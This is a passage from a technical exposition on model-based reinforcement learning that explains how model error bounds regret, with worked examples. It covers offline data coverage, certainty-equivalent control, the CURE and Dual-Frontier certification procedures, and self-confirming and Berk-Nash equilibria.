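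In the second construction, the transition error is as large as possible, but every policy has the same value in M and M-hat. The next state has two parts, and only the first affects the reward. M-hat predicts the first part correctly but always gets the second wrong, so the true and predicted next states never match and the total variation distance is 1.

The reversal in the first construction causes a loss of only 0.05. A tiny error can reverse the ranking of two actions only if they are nearly tied, and the 2e bound limits the loss. Zhu and colleagues consider a similar problem with a third action that wins the prize with probability 0.75. The same model can then be accurate enough to justify switching to the third action but useless for choosing between the other two. Whether to trust a model therefore depends on which actions are being compared and how much their values differ.

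Even when M-hat gives the correct value and gap for the current policy, the change it recommends can make the policy worse. Suppose a policy tosses a fair coin between two actions. In M, the first action gives a reward of 10 and the second gives 0, while in M-hat the rewards are swapped. The policy has a value of 5 and a one-step gap of 5 in both. But M-hat recommends always taking the second action, which lowers the true value to 0. A tester should therefore check the recommended change in M before adopting it.

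### Coverage of an unknown policy

So far we have assumed that e is known, but in practice a developer has to estimate it from data. Researchers have studied what those data must contain in offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed log without trying new actions.

The most demanding condition is all-policy coverage, which requires the log to contain enough of what every candidate policy would do. Jiang and Xie give an example in which this is infeasible. If each of H steps offers two actions and every sequence of actions leads somewhere different, there are 2^H paths, and at least one of them must make up 1/2^H or less of any log. With 20 steps, that is about one in a million. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also says uniform coverage is often unrealistic, because the learner cannot control how past data was collected, but adds that it may be unnecessary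 if the aim is to find one good policy.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a weaker condition called single-policy coverage. Its measure, C*, is the coverage ratio from Geist and colleagues' bound, but taken over state-action pairs instead of states and with the log in place of the test states. C* is 1 if the data come from the optimal policy.

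The same ratio can be defined for any policy. If the ratio is C, the average size of the model error along that policy's path is at most C times the average on the log. In a log with 99 episodes of STOP and one of GO, RIGHT, M-hat's error of 11 averages only 0.11 per episode, which might be mistaken for noise. But GO, RIGHT is 100 times as common under the optimal policy as in the log, so the bound on the average error along the optimal path is 100 × 0.11 = 11. If the log contains no instance of RIGHT, the ratio is infinite. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that when C* is infinite, improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

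Nobody can check C* from the log alone. Suppose half the logged episodes are STOP and half are GO, LEFT. If the true reward for RIGHT is −1, the best policy is to stop, which half the episodes do, so C* is 2 (counting visits per episode). If the true reward is 10, the best policy is GO, RIGHT, which no episode does, so C* is infinite. The log is the same in both cases, so deciding whether it covers the optimal policy requires knowing the reward for RIGHT, which the log doesn't contain.

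Even for a known policy, Jiang and Xie call the coverage ratio "generally inaccessible", because it depends on how often the policy would reach each state in M. But a tester who may run the policy can count how often it visits each state, and do the same for each permitted deviation. A tester with only a log can at least check whether the policy would take actions that never appear in the log. Neither check is possible for an unknown optimal policy.

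### Planning with lower bounds

A planner can reduce its need for coverage by being pessimistic. Let L(π) be a lower confidence bound on J(π), and let π̂ now be the policy with the highest L. For any rival π′,

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) − L(π̂) ≤ J(π′) − L(π′)

The first step holds because L(π̂) is at most J(π̂), and the second because π̂ has the highest lower bound. The shortfall of π̂ against a rival policy is therefore at most the gap between J and L for that rival. Poor data on other policies do not weaken this bound, whereas a planner that uses plain estimates may choose a bad policy because a few lucky samples made it look good.

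Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse a method of this kind that does not need to know C*. With a single state and N samples, its regret is of order √(C*/N), so if C* is a hundred times larger, the method needs a hundred times as much data to keep the same regret. With many states, the regret also grows with the number of states and the horizon length. Jiang and Xie stress that the guarantee applies against any policy the data cover, so it can still be useful when the data don't cover the best policy.

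The planner has computed L(π̂), so someone judging the result can use it as a certificate of the policy's value. They can't evaluate the regret bound, because it depends on the unknown C*. If C* is infinite, a pessimistic planner can be safe and still far from optimal.

Jiang and Xie also note that maximising the worst-case return and minimising the worst-case regret lead to different policies when several models fit the data. Suppose the logged data are consistent with a reward of either 10 or −1 for RIGHT. STOP, LEFT has a return of 1 in both cases, while GO, RIGHT could have a return of −1, so maximising the worst-case return selects STOP, LEFT. The worst-case regret is 9 for STOP, LEFT and 2 for GO, RIGHT, so minimising it selects GO, RIGHT if these are the only two options. Choosing GO, RIGHT about 82% of the time and STOP, LEFT otherwise lowers the worst-case regret to about 1.6. A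 developer for whom a loss of 1 is a disaster should maximise the worst-case return, but should not then describe the policy as having low regret.

We can't tell from a log of the chosen policy's own episodes whether a shortfall comes from the planner or the model. Zhu and colleagues split regret into the part that would remain if the same planner had been given M, and the part caused by giving it M-hat instead. They construct a family of environments in which the total regret is c and the observed episodes are identical, but the planner's share ranges from 0 to c. Any estimate of that share has an average error of at least c/2 in one of these environments, however many episodes are available. The environments differ in what happens after actions that the policy never tries, so distinguishing them requires trying those actions.

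### When planning errors nearly cancel

The 2e bound assumes that the errors for the two policies add up. In smooth problems, they mostly cancel.

Suppose a controller pushes an object with force u, which moves it a distance bu. The target is at distance 1, and the cost is the squared distance from the target plus the squared force, (1 − bu)² + u². The true b is 2, so the best force is 0.4 and the lowest cost is 0.2. The controller can use certainty equivalence, planning as if the estimated model were exact.

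| Estimate of b | Force chosen | Error in the predicted cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.3882 | 0.0159 | 0.00070 |
| 2.01 | 0.3988 | 0.0016 | 0.000007 |

Cutting the error in b to a tenth cuts the prediction error to a tenth but the regret to about a hundredth. The error in b shifts the chosen force proportionally, and because the cost curve is flat at its lowest point, the cost rises with the square of that shift. With the estimate of 2.1, the model underestimates the cost of the chosen force by 0.0159 and the cost of the best force by 0.0144. Adding these errors, as in the 2e bound, gives a regret bound of 0.0303, more than 40 times the true regret.

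*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) studies a standard family of control problems in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus noise, and costs are quadratic. It proves that if the estimated dynamics are within e of the true ones, the regret of certainty-equivalent control is at most a constant times e². Estimation error usually shrinks as 1/√N with N samples, so this bound shrinks as 1/N. An earlier method by Dean and colleagues, which explicitly guards against model error, has a regret bound proportional to e.

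The result holds only if e is small enough, and the constants can require it to be very small. One version of the bound contains the factor 200Γ⁹, where Γ is one plus the largest norm of the matrices that describe the dynamics, the optimal cost and the optimal controller. With Γ = 3 and everything else as favourable as possible, the guarantee applies only to errors up to about 0.0005. With a larger error, the controller may fail to stabilise the system, which makes the long-run cost infinite. Mania and colleagues find that the cautious method tolerates larger errors, while certainty equivalence does better once the model is accurate. The constants also depend on the true system, so the theorem explains why certainty equivalence often works but does not show that a particular controller will.

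Smoothness doesn't help if the controller has to act to learn. In *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (October 2026), Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues studied a linear system whose controller cannot see the state directly. The controller knows the dynamics, so the only error is in its estimate of the current state. Each observation is the state multiplied by the action, plus noise, so larger actions give clearer observations.

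A certainty-equivalent controller treats its estimate as the true state. If the estimate is close to zero, the controller takes a small action and learns almost nothing, so the estimate tends to stay close to zero while the real state drifts. If the estimate starts at exactly zero, the controller never acts or learns anything.

The paper compares this controller with the best sequence of actions fixed in advance, which ignores observations. The outcome depends on q, which measures how much information the controller's own actions produce.

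- If q is very low, no controller beats the fixed sequence by more than a constant amount, however long the run.
- In a middle range, the best controller's advantage grows in proportion to the length of the run, while the certainty-equivalent controller's advantage stays constant. Its regret therefore grows in proportion as well.
- If q is high, the advantage of certainty equivalence also grows in proportion.

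The middle range can be wide. If the state shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step when left alone, and to 0.5 under the best control with full information, the range runs from about 0.13 to 0.75 under the paper's formulas. A simple change to the controller is enough to produce the growing advantage in this range. The controller adds a fixed amount to its action to get a clear observation when the estimate is small, the uncertainty is high and it has not probed recently.

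If the estimate is exact, the certainty-equivalent action is the best one in every state and the one-step gap is zero. But the controller is not optimal, so the one-shot deviation principle implies that some single change of action must help in the real problem. A tester can find that change only by including the value of what the controller would learn from it.

### Using advantages in the model

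The argument for the 2e bound compares π̂ with π* inside M-hat, so it needs the modelled value of an unknown policy. Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, derive a decomposition that needs only the modelled values of the policy being judged. With rewards instead of their costs, and without discounting, it is

J(π*) − J(π) = (modelled advantages along π*'s path) + (model errors along π*'s path) − (model errors along π's path)

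Both paths are in M, each term is an expected sum over the episode, and the advantages and errors use V̂^π. When π is STOP, LEFT, the best policy's path is GO, RIGHT. Each action on that path has an advantage of −1 in M-hat, for a sum of −2. The model error is 11 on that path and 0 on the path of STOP, LEFT, so the total is −2 + 11 − 0 = 9.

The first term connects the gap in M-hat to regret in M. If no single change gains more than g in any state of M-hat, the modelled advantages add up to at most Hg over H steps, and the rest of the regret comes from model error. The planner therefore only has to make the modelled advantages small in the states that a good policy visits, rather than find the best policy in M-hat, which can take a number of simulated steps exponential in the horizon. Vemula and colleagues show that making these advantages small takes a number of steps polynomial in the horizon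 if the planner can sample from a distribution that covers those states, such as one based on expert demonstrations.

The decomposition also changes what counts as a good model. In one example from Vemula and colleagues, only the action in a single state, A, matters much, because a mistake there leads to the one heavily penalised state. A model that is right about A and wrong everywhere else is better for planning than a model that is wrong only about A, even though its prediction error is higher. They therefore fit models by comparing the value, under the model, of the predicted next state with that of the observed one, so that errors count in proportion to their effect on value.

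A tester can easily measure the judged policy's part of this calculation by running the policy in M and comparing the results with V̂^π. The other two terms still depend on which states π* would visit, so the decomposition requires data from those states even though it removes the need to know the best policy's modelled value.

### Searching for the policy on which the model errs most

A policy's regret can be bounded without knowing the optimal policy if the model's error is bounded for every policy at once. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) treats model fitting as a game in which an adversary looks for the policy whose true and modelled values differ most, and the model's designer tries to make that difference small. If the largest difference is at most e, a policy with zero regret in M-hat has a true regret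 of at most 2e.

The adversary's task is itself a reinforcement learning problem, called the Error-MDP in the paper. It has the same states and transitions as M, but the reward for an action is the Wasserstein distance between the true and predicted distributions of its next state. This is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If modelled values change by at most K per unit of distance, every policy's value error is at most γK times the best total reward in the Error-MDP. The basic version assumes known rewards. If reward errors counted too, the best policy in the Error-MDP for the two-state example would be GO, RIGHT, which collects 11.

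The theorem gives only an upper bound, although Dann, Mansour and Mohri describe the relation as a duality. A policy can collect a large reward for prediction errors that do not affect value, as in the construction where the model always predicts an irrelevant half of the next state wrongly.

Like a search for a better policy, this search can only give a lower bound, in this case on e. Finding GO, RIGHT proves that e is at least 11, but the adversary can only notice the error at RIGHT by trying RIGHT in M. The paper's guarantees contain a coverage constant that it calls "the critical bottleneck".

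The paper tested the search as a way of improving models in five simulated control tasks, where the initial data under-represented the regions with the most difficult dynamics, such as contact with the ground. Adversarial sampling reduced prediction errors in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary fitting. On the Pendulum task, the error in those regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error over the whole task rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The comparison favours adversarial sampling because it collected more data, while the ordinary model was fitted only to the biased initial data.

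A second test was fairer, since both methods collected a million steps of their own data. The ordinary method gathered data with a policy trained to earn reward, and the new one used a policy trained to find model errors. Fresh policies then trained entirely inside each finished model and ran in the real tasks (also simulations). Policies from the adversarially trained models came close to the best possible reward on all four tasks, while policies from the ordinary models failed on three. A developer who can still collect data should therefore use some of it to find the model's errors, even in states the current policy would never reach.

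## Certifying a planner against named alternatives

A regret bound requires the value of an unknown optimal policy, but a comparison with a named rival involves only two known policies. Two procedures from 2026 use such comparisons. CURE (Kim et al., November) compares a planner with each action on a fixed list, and Dual-Frontier (Zhu et al., September) compares a proposed change with the behaviour already in use. Both subtract an allowance for the model's error from the gain that the model predicts.

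### The CURE certificate

In CURE's setting, a planner receives a scene, picks one action from the list by scoring generated videos, and carries it out to the end. The video model is trained on logged clips in which an earlier policy, the logging policy, chose the actions.

Kim and colleagues start from a regret bound for a planner π:

regret of π ≤ [û(π*) − û(π)] + ε × ‖α_π* − α_π‖

Here û is the expected utility according to the model. The support weight α_π is the planner's probability for an action divided by the logging policy's probability for it. The bars denote a root mean square over the log, so the last factor is large when either policy relies on actions that are rare in the log. ε is the root mean square of the model's error after removing the part shared by all actions in a scene, which doesn't affect their ranking.

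Because the unknown π* appears in both terms, CURE replaces it with the rule "always take action b" and calculates how much the planner gains over that rule:

Cert_b = [û(π) − û(b)] − ε̂ × ‖α̂_b − α̂_π‖

The hats on ε and α mark estimates. The true gain over b differs from the predicted gain by the model's error for the planner minus its error for b. This difference is the average over the log of the model's error times (α_π − α_b). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most the root mean square of the model's error times the root mean square of (α_π − α_b), which is the amount Cert_b subtracts.

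The planner passes if Cert_b is above −τ for every action b, where τ is a chosen tolerance. Switching from a passing planner to any one fixed action therefore gains less than τ, which bounds an equilibrium gap.

To try this on the two-state example, treat STOP and "GO, RIGHT" as two actions in a single scene. M-hat predicts 1 and −1, so the predicted gain of STOP is 2. The model errors are 0 and 11, which become −5.5 and 5.5 after removing their average, so ε is 5.5. The result depends on how often the log contains GO, RIGHT:

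| Share of GO, RIGHT in the log | Difference in support | Amount subtracted | Certificate for STOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 11.0 | −9.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 18.3 | −16.3 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 55.3 | −53.3 |

STOP actually earns 9 less than GO, RIGHT, so the certificate is exact for an evenly split log and too pessimistic for the other two logs. In all three cases, STOP correctly fails unless the tolerance is above 9.

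In practice, ε also has to be estimated from data. Kim and colleagues hold out some clips and measure the difference between each clip's actual and predicted utility. They then regress these differences on the scene and action, which separates the model's systematic error from random variation in outcomes.

### What an average over scenes misses

Suppose there are two equally likely scenes and two actions, A and B. A gives a reward of 1 in the first scene and 0 in the second, and B does the reverse. A planner that flips a coin gets an average reward of 0.5, the same as always taking A or always taking B. If the model is exact, both certificates are 0 and the planner passes with any positive tolerance. But the best policy picks the right action in each scene and gets 1, so the planner's regret is 0.5. With ten equally likely scenes and ten actions, each giving 1 in a different scene and 0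 elsewhere, a planner could pass with a regret of 0.9.

This failure occurs because the deviation class contains only rules that ignore the scene. The averaged certificate works better when the error is in the model. If the model predicts 0.5 for everything and A and B appear equally often in the log, ε is 0.5 and each certificate is −0.5, so the coin-flipping planner fails at any tolerance below 0.5.

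Kim and colleagues also define a certificate for a single scene, which drops the average over scenes. In the scene where A is best, an exact model gives the coin flip a utility of 0.5 and A a utility of 1. The certificate for A is therefore −0.5, and the planner fails unless the tolerance is above 0.5.

The per-scene test includes only covered actions, those whose support weight is below a cap. A decision that passes is within τ of the best covered action. If the log has no example of B in the scene where B is best, a planner that always takes A passes in that scene with a certificate of 0, although its regret there is 1.

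### From a failed certificate to a repair

CURE stands for "Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore", and it uses the certificate to choose between these repairs:

1. **Certify.** Train three versions of the model on the same log: an ordinary one, one that gives rare actions more weight, and one that is then trained further on the actions the planner favours. Compute the certificates for each.
2. **Explore.** If no version passes, find poorly covered actions that the model rates below the planner's choice. Carry them out, add the clips to the log, retrain and return to step 1, until a version passes or the budget for new clips runs out.
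3. **Upweight.** Among the versions that pass, keep the one whose lowest certificate is highest.
4. **Rollout.** In each new scene, list the actions whose predicted utility is within 2ε̂ of the best. If only one remains, take it. If the list includes a poorly covered action, collect data on it. Otherwise, generate twice as many videos per action, consider twice as many candidates and repeat.

In step 2, CURE collects clips for each action in proportion to its shortfall. With 10,000 clips, ten actions and a cap of 20, each action needs at least 1/(10 × 20) of the clips, or 50. An action missing from the log is 50 clips short, and one with 20 clips is 30 short.

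Kim and colleagues tested CURE on a simulated ball-kicking task, a simulated robot arm and Language-Table, in which a robot pushes blocks around a table. They scaled regret so that the best action on the list scores 0 and a random action scores 1 on average. They also varied how often the logging policy departed from its default action, from 25% of clips (high support) to 5% (partial) and 0.5% (low).

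On simulated Language-Table, 22% of decisions passed the per-scene test. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When the same share of decisions was selected by PSNR, a measure of how closely a video matches the real one, the selected decisions had higher average regret than the rest (0.49 compared with 0.26). The rank correlation between certificate and regret was −0.67 overall but only −0.40 among decisions from the same trained model, so part of the overall figure comes from differences between models. Fewer decisions passed when data were scarce, with the share falling from 37% at high support to 25% at partial support and 4% at low support.

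Each repair helped under different conditions. At partial support on the same task, the two reweighting steps cut regret from 0.25 to 0.14. At low support they made no difference, and neither did raising the number of candidate actions above 16, because extra simulation reduces noise but not the model's bias. Collecting 300 clips where support was missing cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Regret fell only to 0.38 when the extra clips came from the logging policy or from where the model was most uncertain. Spreading the clips evenly over all actions did almost as well as CURE in this test, because nearly every action lacked data.

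The table shows average regret over four of the test domains. The strongest baseline runs ten models and scores each action by a lower bound on its utility.

| | Low support | Partial support | High support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no repair | 0.693 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Lower bound from ten models | 0.428 | 0.236 | 0.127 |
| CURE without new clips | 0.605 | 0.178 | 0.107 |
| CURE | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

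At low support, most of CURE's improvement comes from new data. One of the four domains uses real robot video, where nobody can go back and try the other actions. A separate model scores their outcomes instead, so the regret figures for that domain are estimates.

### Why a failure does not reveal its cause

CURE's data include actions the planner would not have chosen, which makes it possible to look for the cause of a failure. The planner's own episodes would not be enough to tell a bad planner from a bad model, as a version of the construction by Zhu and colleagues illustrates.

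Suppose a prize is worth 10 and there are three actions. Action A never leads to the prize, C always does, and B does with probability p. The planner considers only A and B, and picks A if they tie. Its model wrongly predicts that no action leads to the prize, so the planner takes A, earns 0 and has a regret of 10.

With the true model, the same planner would take B and earn 10p on average. The wrong model therefore accounts for 10p of the loss, and the planner's failure to consider C accounts for the remaining 10(1 − p). The episodes don't reveal this split, because each one consists of action A followed by no prize, whatever p is.

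Any estimate of the planner's share of the loss therefore has the same distribution in both extreme cases, where the correct answers are 0 and 10. Its distances from those two answers add up to at least 10, so in at least one case its average error must be at least 5, half the regret. Always answering 5 is never off by more than that. Knowing the planner's code and the model doesn't help, even though the model correctly predicts the result of A.

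Zhu and colleagues checked this on 400 pairs of simulated worlds that differed only in one untried action. Targeted trials raised the accuracy of assigning blame from 50.25%, about the same as guessing, to 100%.

### Dual-Frontier's acceptance rule

Since past failures don't identify their cause, Dual-Frontier tests each proposed change instead. It compares a candidate behaviour with a reference, usually the current one, by computing

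T = S − B − ξ

S is the candidate's predicted advantage over the reference, estimated from simulated episodes. B is a bound on the model's error in that advantage, and ξ allows for the limited number of simulations. There are three possible outcomes:

- If T is positive, the agent adopts the change.
- If S is above ξ but T is not positive, the agent keeps the reference and collects real data on the comparison.
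- If S is at most ξ, the agent keeps the reference and sets the candidate aside.

In the ten-step problem with a 1% transition error, B is 0.9, twice the largest value error of 0.45. If ξ is 0.2, the agent adopts a change with a predicted gain of 1.2, collects data on one with a gain of 1.0, and sets aside one with a gain of 0.1.

The rule is much better at preventing harmful changes than at finding good ones. Suppose the agent in the two-state example already follows GO, RIGHT and its model is M-hat. Switching to STOP, LEFT has a predicted gain of 2 but a true loss of 9, so any valid B is at least 11. The rule rejects the change, and the agent keeps earning 10. If the agent instead follows STOP, LEFT, M-hat predicts that switching to GO, RIGHT would lose 2. The agent rejects the switch without collecting any data and misses a gain of 9.

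### Calibrating the error bound

Split conformal calibration can provide B, using past comparisons whose true advantages are known. Suppose there are 99 such comparisons and the target failure rate α is 10%.

1. Using separate data, fit a score u that predicts the size of the model's error for each comparison.
2. For each of the 99 comparisons, subtract u from the actual error.
3. Sort the 99 differences and take the 90th smallest.
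4. For a new comparison, set B to its score u plus that number, or to zero if the sum is negative.

If the new comparison comes from the same population as the old ones, its difference is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the 90th smallest old difference, so the chance that the error exceeds B is also at most 10%. If ξ fails with probability δ, a request leads the agent to adopt a change that does not help with probability at most α + δ.

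This is the chance per request, so the failure rate among adopted changes can be much higher. If α + δ is 10% and the agent adopts a fifth of the proposed changes, up to half of those it adopts could be useless or harmful. Zhu and colleagues state this limit.

### The guarantee of non-decreasing return

An agent can also apply the rule separately in each state, taking the candidate's action where T is positive and the reference action elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues prove that the combined policy's expected return is at least as high as the reference policy's. By the performance difference lemma, the combined policy's gain equals the sum of the reference policy's advantages for the adopted actions, averaged over the states the combined policy visits. Each adopted action has an advantage of at least T, which is positive, so the total can't be negative. The proof requires the error bounds to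 hold simultaneously in every state the agent could reach.

With an exact model, this procedure can correct the policy STOP, LEFT in two rounds. In the first round, RIGHT has an advantage of 10 in s1, so the agent adopts it. GO has an advantage of −1 in s0, so the agent keeps STOP. The return from s0 stays at 1 because the agent never reaches s1. In the second round, the policy STOP, RIGHT is the reference and GO has an advantage of 9, so the agent adopts it and reaches the best policy. With M-hat, both changes have a negative predicted advantage, so the agent keeps STOP, LEFT and the regret stays at 9. The return does not decrease in either case, so both outcomes satisfy the theorem.

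Split conformal calibration doesn't guarantee that the bounds hold in every state at once. For small problems, Zhu and colleagues use an audit that samples next states from every state-action pair. The agent can reuse the result for any later comparison on the same task. In a test with eight state-action pairs, one audit took 664 samples and covered 200 comparisons. Repeating the audit for each comparison would have taken 350,400 samples.

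Audits still need many samples when the gain is small, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the gain. Zhu and colleagues prove that this rate is unavoidable. For a ten-step task with 16 states, four actions and known rewards between 0 and 1, their formula requires about 25 million samples to certify a gain of 0.9 with 95% confidence, even if the model is exact.

### Results on simulated worlds and tool use

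In simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, Zhu and colleagues could compute the true effect of every change. Over 11,520 requests, adopting every change with a positive predicted gain was harmful in 5.10% of cases. Dual-Frontier reduced this to 0.30%.

They also tested the rule on language models that call software tools. An agent, either Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B, wrote a tool call. A second model, Qwen-AgentWorld, proposed a revision and predicted its consequences. They then used each rule to decide whether to accept the same revision. The table gives the percentage of correct tool calls, averaged over three benchmarks.

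| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent's own call | 63.46 | 73.95 |
| Accept every revision | 50.81 | 50.66 |
| Accept if confidence is high | 68.70 | 72.51 |
| Accept if predicted risk is low | 75.60 | 76.57 |
| Accept if repeated predictions agree | 80.05 | 80.96 |
| Accept if S is positive | 84.57 | 85.76 |
| Dual-Frontier | 91.62 | 92.03 |

Accepting every revision made both agents worse, so the choice of rule matters. Dual-Frontier scored about 11 points higher than the best competing rule. Part of that lead comes from using S, since accepting whenever S is positive beats the other rules even without the allowances for error, which add another 6 to 7 points. Dual-Frontier was also calibrated on the correct answers for 20% of the requests, while the confidence, risk and agreement rules used fixed thresholds. Tuning those thresholds on the same answers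 would have made the comparison fairer.

### What neither procedure certifies

Both procedures consider only the alternatives someone proposes. A CURE regret of 0 means the planner chose the best action on the list, but a robot could push a block in many ways that are not on it. Dual-Frontier likewise depends on the method that proposes its candidates. Its rule also rejects changes whose gains are too small or too uncertain to certify, so a run of rejections does not show that the current policy is good.

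To judge the current policy, a tester should therefore report an upper limit on the gain from switching to each rival, which is S + B + ξ if ξ covers errors in both directions. For the switch from STOP, LEFT to GO, RIGHT, with exact simulation, this limit is −2 + 11 + 0 = 9, which equals the true gain. The largest of these limits is an upper bound on the equilibrium gap for that list of rivals.

Actions without data are a harder problem, because the estimated error may be wrong for those actions. Suppose the log never contains RIGHT, and the tester's regression assumes that the model is as accurate for RIGHT as elsewhere. The estimated error is then 0, so CURE's averaged certificate for STOP against GO, RIGHT becomes 2 − 0 = 2, and STOP passes with a regret of 9. If Dual-Frontier's calibration data also omit RIGHT, B could be close to 0, and an agent that follows GO, RIGHT would switch to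 STOP, LEFT and lose 9. Zhu and colleagues warn that a certificate from one policy's data does not extend to a policy that takes actions absent from those data.

CURE's per-scene formula uses the same ε̂ everywhere, so an estimate that is right on average can also fail in a particular scene. Suppose the choice between STOP and GO, RIGHT is one scene in a hundred, and the model is exact in the other 99. Then ε̂ is 5.5/√100 = 0.55. If the log is evenly split, the certificate for STOP in that scene is 2 − 0.55 × 2 = 0.9, but the true figure is −9.

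Experiments on learned models suggest that such errors are common enough to matter. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) studied how well models predict the effect of changing an action, which both procedures rely on. In a simulated running task, the internal states of three models contained usable information about the robot's current speed, but the models' predictions of how different actions would change that speed five steps later were worse than predicting no effect. Five models of another design did not fail as badly.

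The problem occurred even when reward predictions were accurate. Vakalis compared five sizes of the TD-MPC2 model on the same running task. All five predicted rewards well, but the largest predicted the robot's motion least accurately, and its return collapsed. Five models from one training recipe are a small sample.

Disagreement between models is a common substitute for measured error, but its accuracy also depends on the data. In one family of models, Vakalis found a rank correlation of 0.68 between disagreement and true error for actions like those of a trained policy, but only 0.03 for random actions. A formula that added a measure of distance from the training data improved the ranking within that family but slightly worsened it in two others, where the correlation fell from 0.776 to 0.756 and from 0.417 to 0.388.

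If real trials are safe, a tester can run the planner and its rival in the true environment instead of estimating the model's error. Zhu and colleagues give a margin by which the planner's average reward must exceed the rival's to certify an improvement. If total rewards lie between 0 and 10, about 600 pairs of episodes are enough for a margin of 1 at 95% confidence. The tester has to repeat the test for each new rival.

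## Policies that pass every test in a model fitted to their own data

Many programs learn by repeatedly running the current policy, fitting a model to the results and planning a new policy in that model. If the new policy is the same as the old one, the process has reached a fixed point. The policy is then optimal in the model, and the model fits the data the policy produces, but the policy's regret in the true environment can still be large.

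In the two-state example, M-hat gives RIGHT a reward of −1 instead of 10, so planning in M-hat leads to the policy STOP, LEFT. M-hat predicts that policy's rewards exactly, so refitting changes neither the model nor the policy, and the regret stays at 9 however many episodes the program runs.

Many other errors would have the same effect, because STOP is optimal in any model where both rewards in s1 are at most 1. A program that assumes every untried action in s1 has a reward of 0 will always choose STOP, whereas one that assumes a reward of 5 will choose GO and find the reward of 10 within two episodes.

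### Beliefs that are correct only where the agent acts

Game theorists call such a fixed point a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player's strategy is the best response to that player's beliefs. The beliefs are correct about everything the player observes when everyone follows their strategies, but can be wrong about what would happen otherwise. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) credits the idea to Battigalli in 1987 and, independently, Fudenberg and Levine in 1993.

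With one decision-maker, a policy π is self-confirming if there is a model that meets two conditions:

- π is optimal in the model.
- The model has the true rewards and next-state probabilities for every state and action that occurs when π runs in M.

An optimal policy is always self-confirming, since the model can be M itself. STOP, LEFT and STOP, RIGHT are also self-confirming; STOP, RIGHT is optimal in a model that gives RIGHT a reward of 0.5. The true one-step gap of STOP, RIGHT is 9 in s0, which the policy visits in every episode. A self-confirming policy can therefore fail even a one-step test in M at states it visits.

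Wrong beliefs about untried actions do less damage in some games. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reviews results by Kalai and Lehrer on repeated games in which players see every action and know their own payoffs. In these games, players with such beliefs always behave as they would in some Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by deviating alone. The result fails when players also have to predict their own rewards. An agent may then believe that any departure from its policy would be catastrophic, and so never collect the evidence that would correct this belief.

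### When no available model is right

M-hat could have represented the true reward for RIGHT, but the program had no data on it. A different problem arises when every model the program can fit is wrong. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, define a fixed point for this case, the Berk-Nash equilibrium. Let Q be the true next-state probabilities, Q_θ those of a candidate model with parameters θ, and m(s, a) the long-run share of time in which the agent takes action a in state s. The misfit of a model is

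K(m, θ) = Σ m(s, a) × E[ ln( Q(s′|s, a) / Q_θ(s′|s, a) ) ]

where the expectation is over true next states s′. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another, weighted by how often the agent encounters each case. A policy and its long-run distribution m form a Berk-Nash equilibrium if the agent has a belief over the candidate models such that

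- the policy is optimal in the average of the models, weighted by the belief;
- the belief gives weight only to models with the smallest misfit; and
- m is the distribution that the policy produces in the true environment.

If the smallest misfit is zero, the model is exactly right wherever the agent acts, so the policy is self-confirming.

Esponda and Pouzo's first example is a monopolist who offers one unit per period at a low or a high price. A sale in one period makes a sale in the next more likely, but the monopolist believes that only the current price affects the chance of a sale. Suppose the prices are 2 and 3, production costs nothing, and the chances of a sale are as follows.

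| | Low price (2) | High price (3) |
|---|---|---|
| True chance after a period without a sale | 40% | 20% |
| True chance after a sale | 80% | 60% |
| Chance in the monopolist's model at equilibrium | 60% | 40% |

The best long-run policy is to always charge the low price. The share m of periods with a sale then satisfies m = 0.4(1 − m) + 0.8m, so m is 2/3 and the average profit is 1.33 per period.

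The monopolist instead compares each price multiplied by its observed sale rate.

1. If the price is always low, an occasional high price sells 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 47% of the time. It seems to earn 1.40 instead of 1.33, so the monopolist raises the price more often.
2. If the price is always high, sales occur in a third of periods and the profit is 1.00. An occasional low price sells 53% of the time and seems to earn 1.07, so the monopolist lowers the price more often.
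3. If the monopolist picks each price half the time at random, sales occur in half of all periods. The low price sells 60% of the time and the high price 40%, so both earn 1.20 and there is no reason to change.

The third case is an equilibrium. The model predicts the average profit correctly and shows no gain from changing the price, but the policy earns 0.13 less per period than it could. In the true environment, charging the low price once after a period without a sale gains 0.10 immediately and 0.17 later, by making further sales more likely. After a sale, the same change loses 0.10 immediately and gains 0.17 later. The true one-step gaps are therefore 0.27 and 0.07. Under a policy of always charging the low price, a third of periods follow one without a sale and two thirds follow a sale. The average of the two gaps, weighted by these frequencies, is the regret of 0.13 per period.

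More experimentation would not help this monopolist, who already charges each price half the time. The error is visible in the existing sales records once they are sorted by the previous period's outcome. At the low price, sales occur 80% of the time after a sale and 40% of the time otherwise, but the model predicts 60% in both cases because it has no parameter for the effect of the previous outcome.

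With other numbers, the monopolist can also set prices that are too low. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker does not realise that layoffs are more common when new jobs are scarce. The worker becomes too pessimistic about finding another job and accepts wages that are too low.

### Refinements based on experimentation

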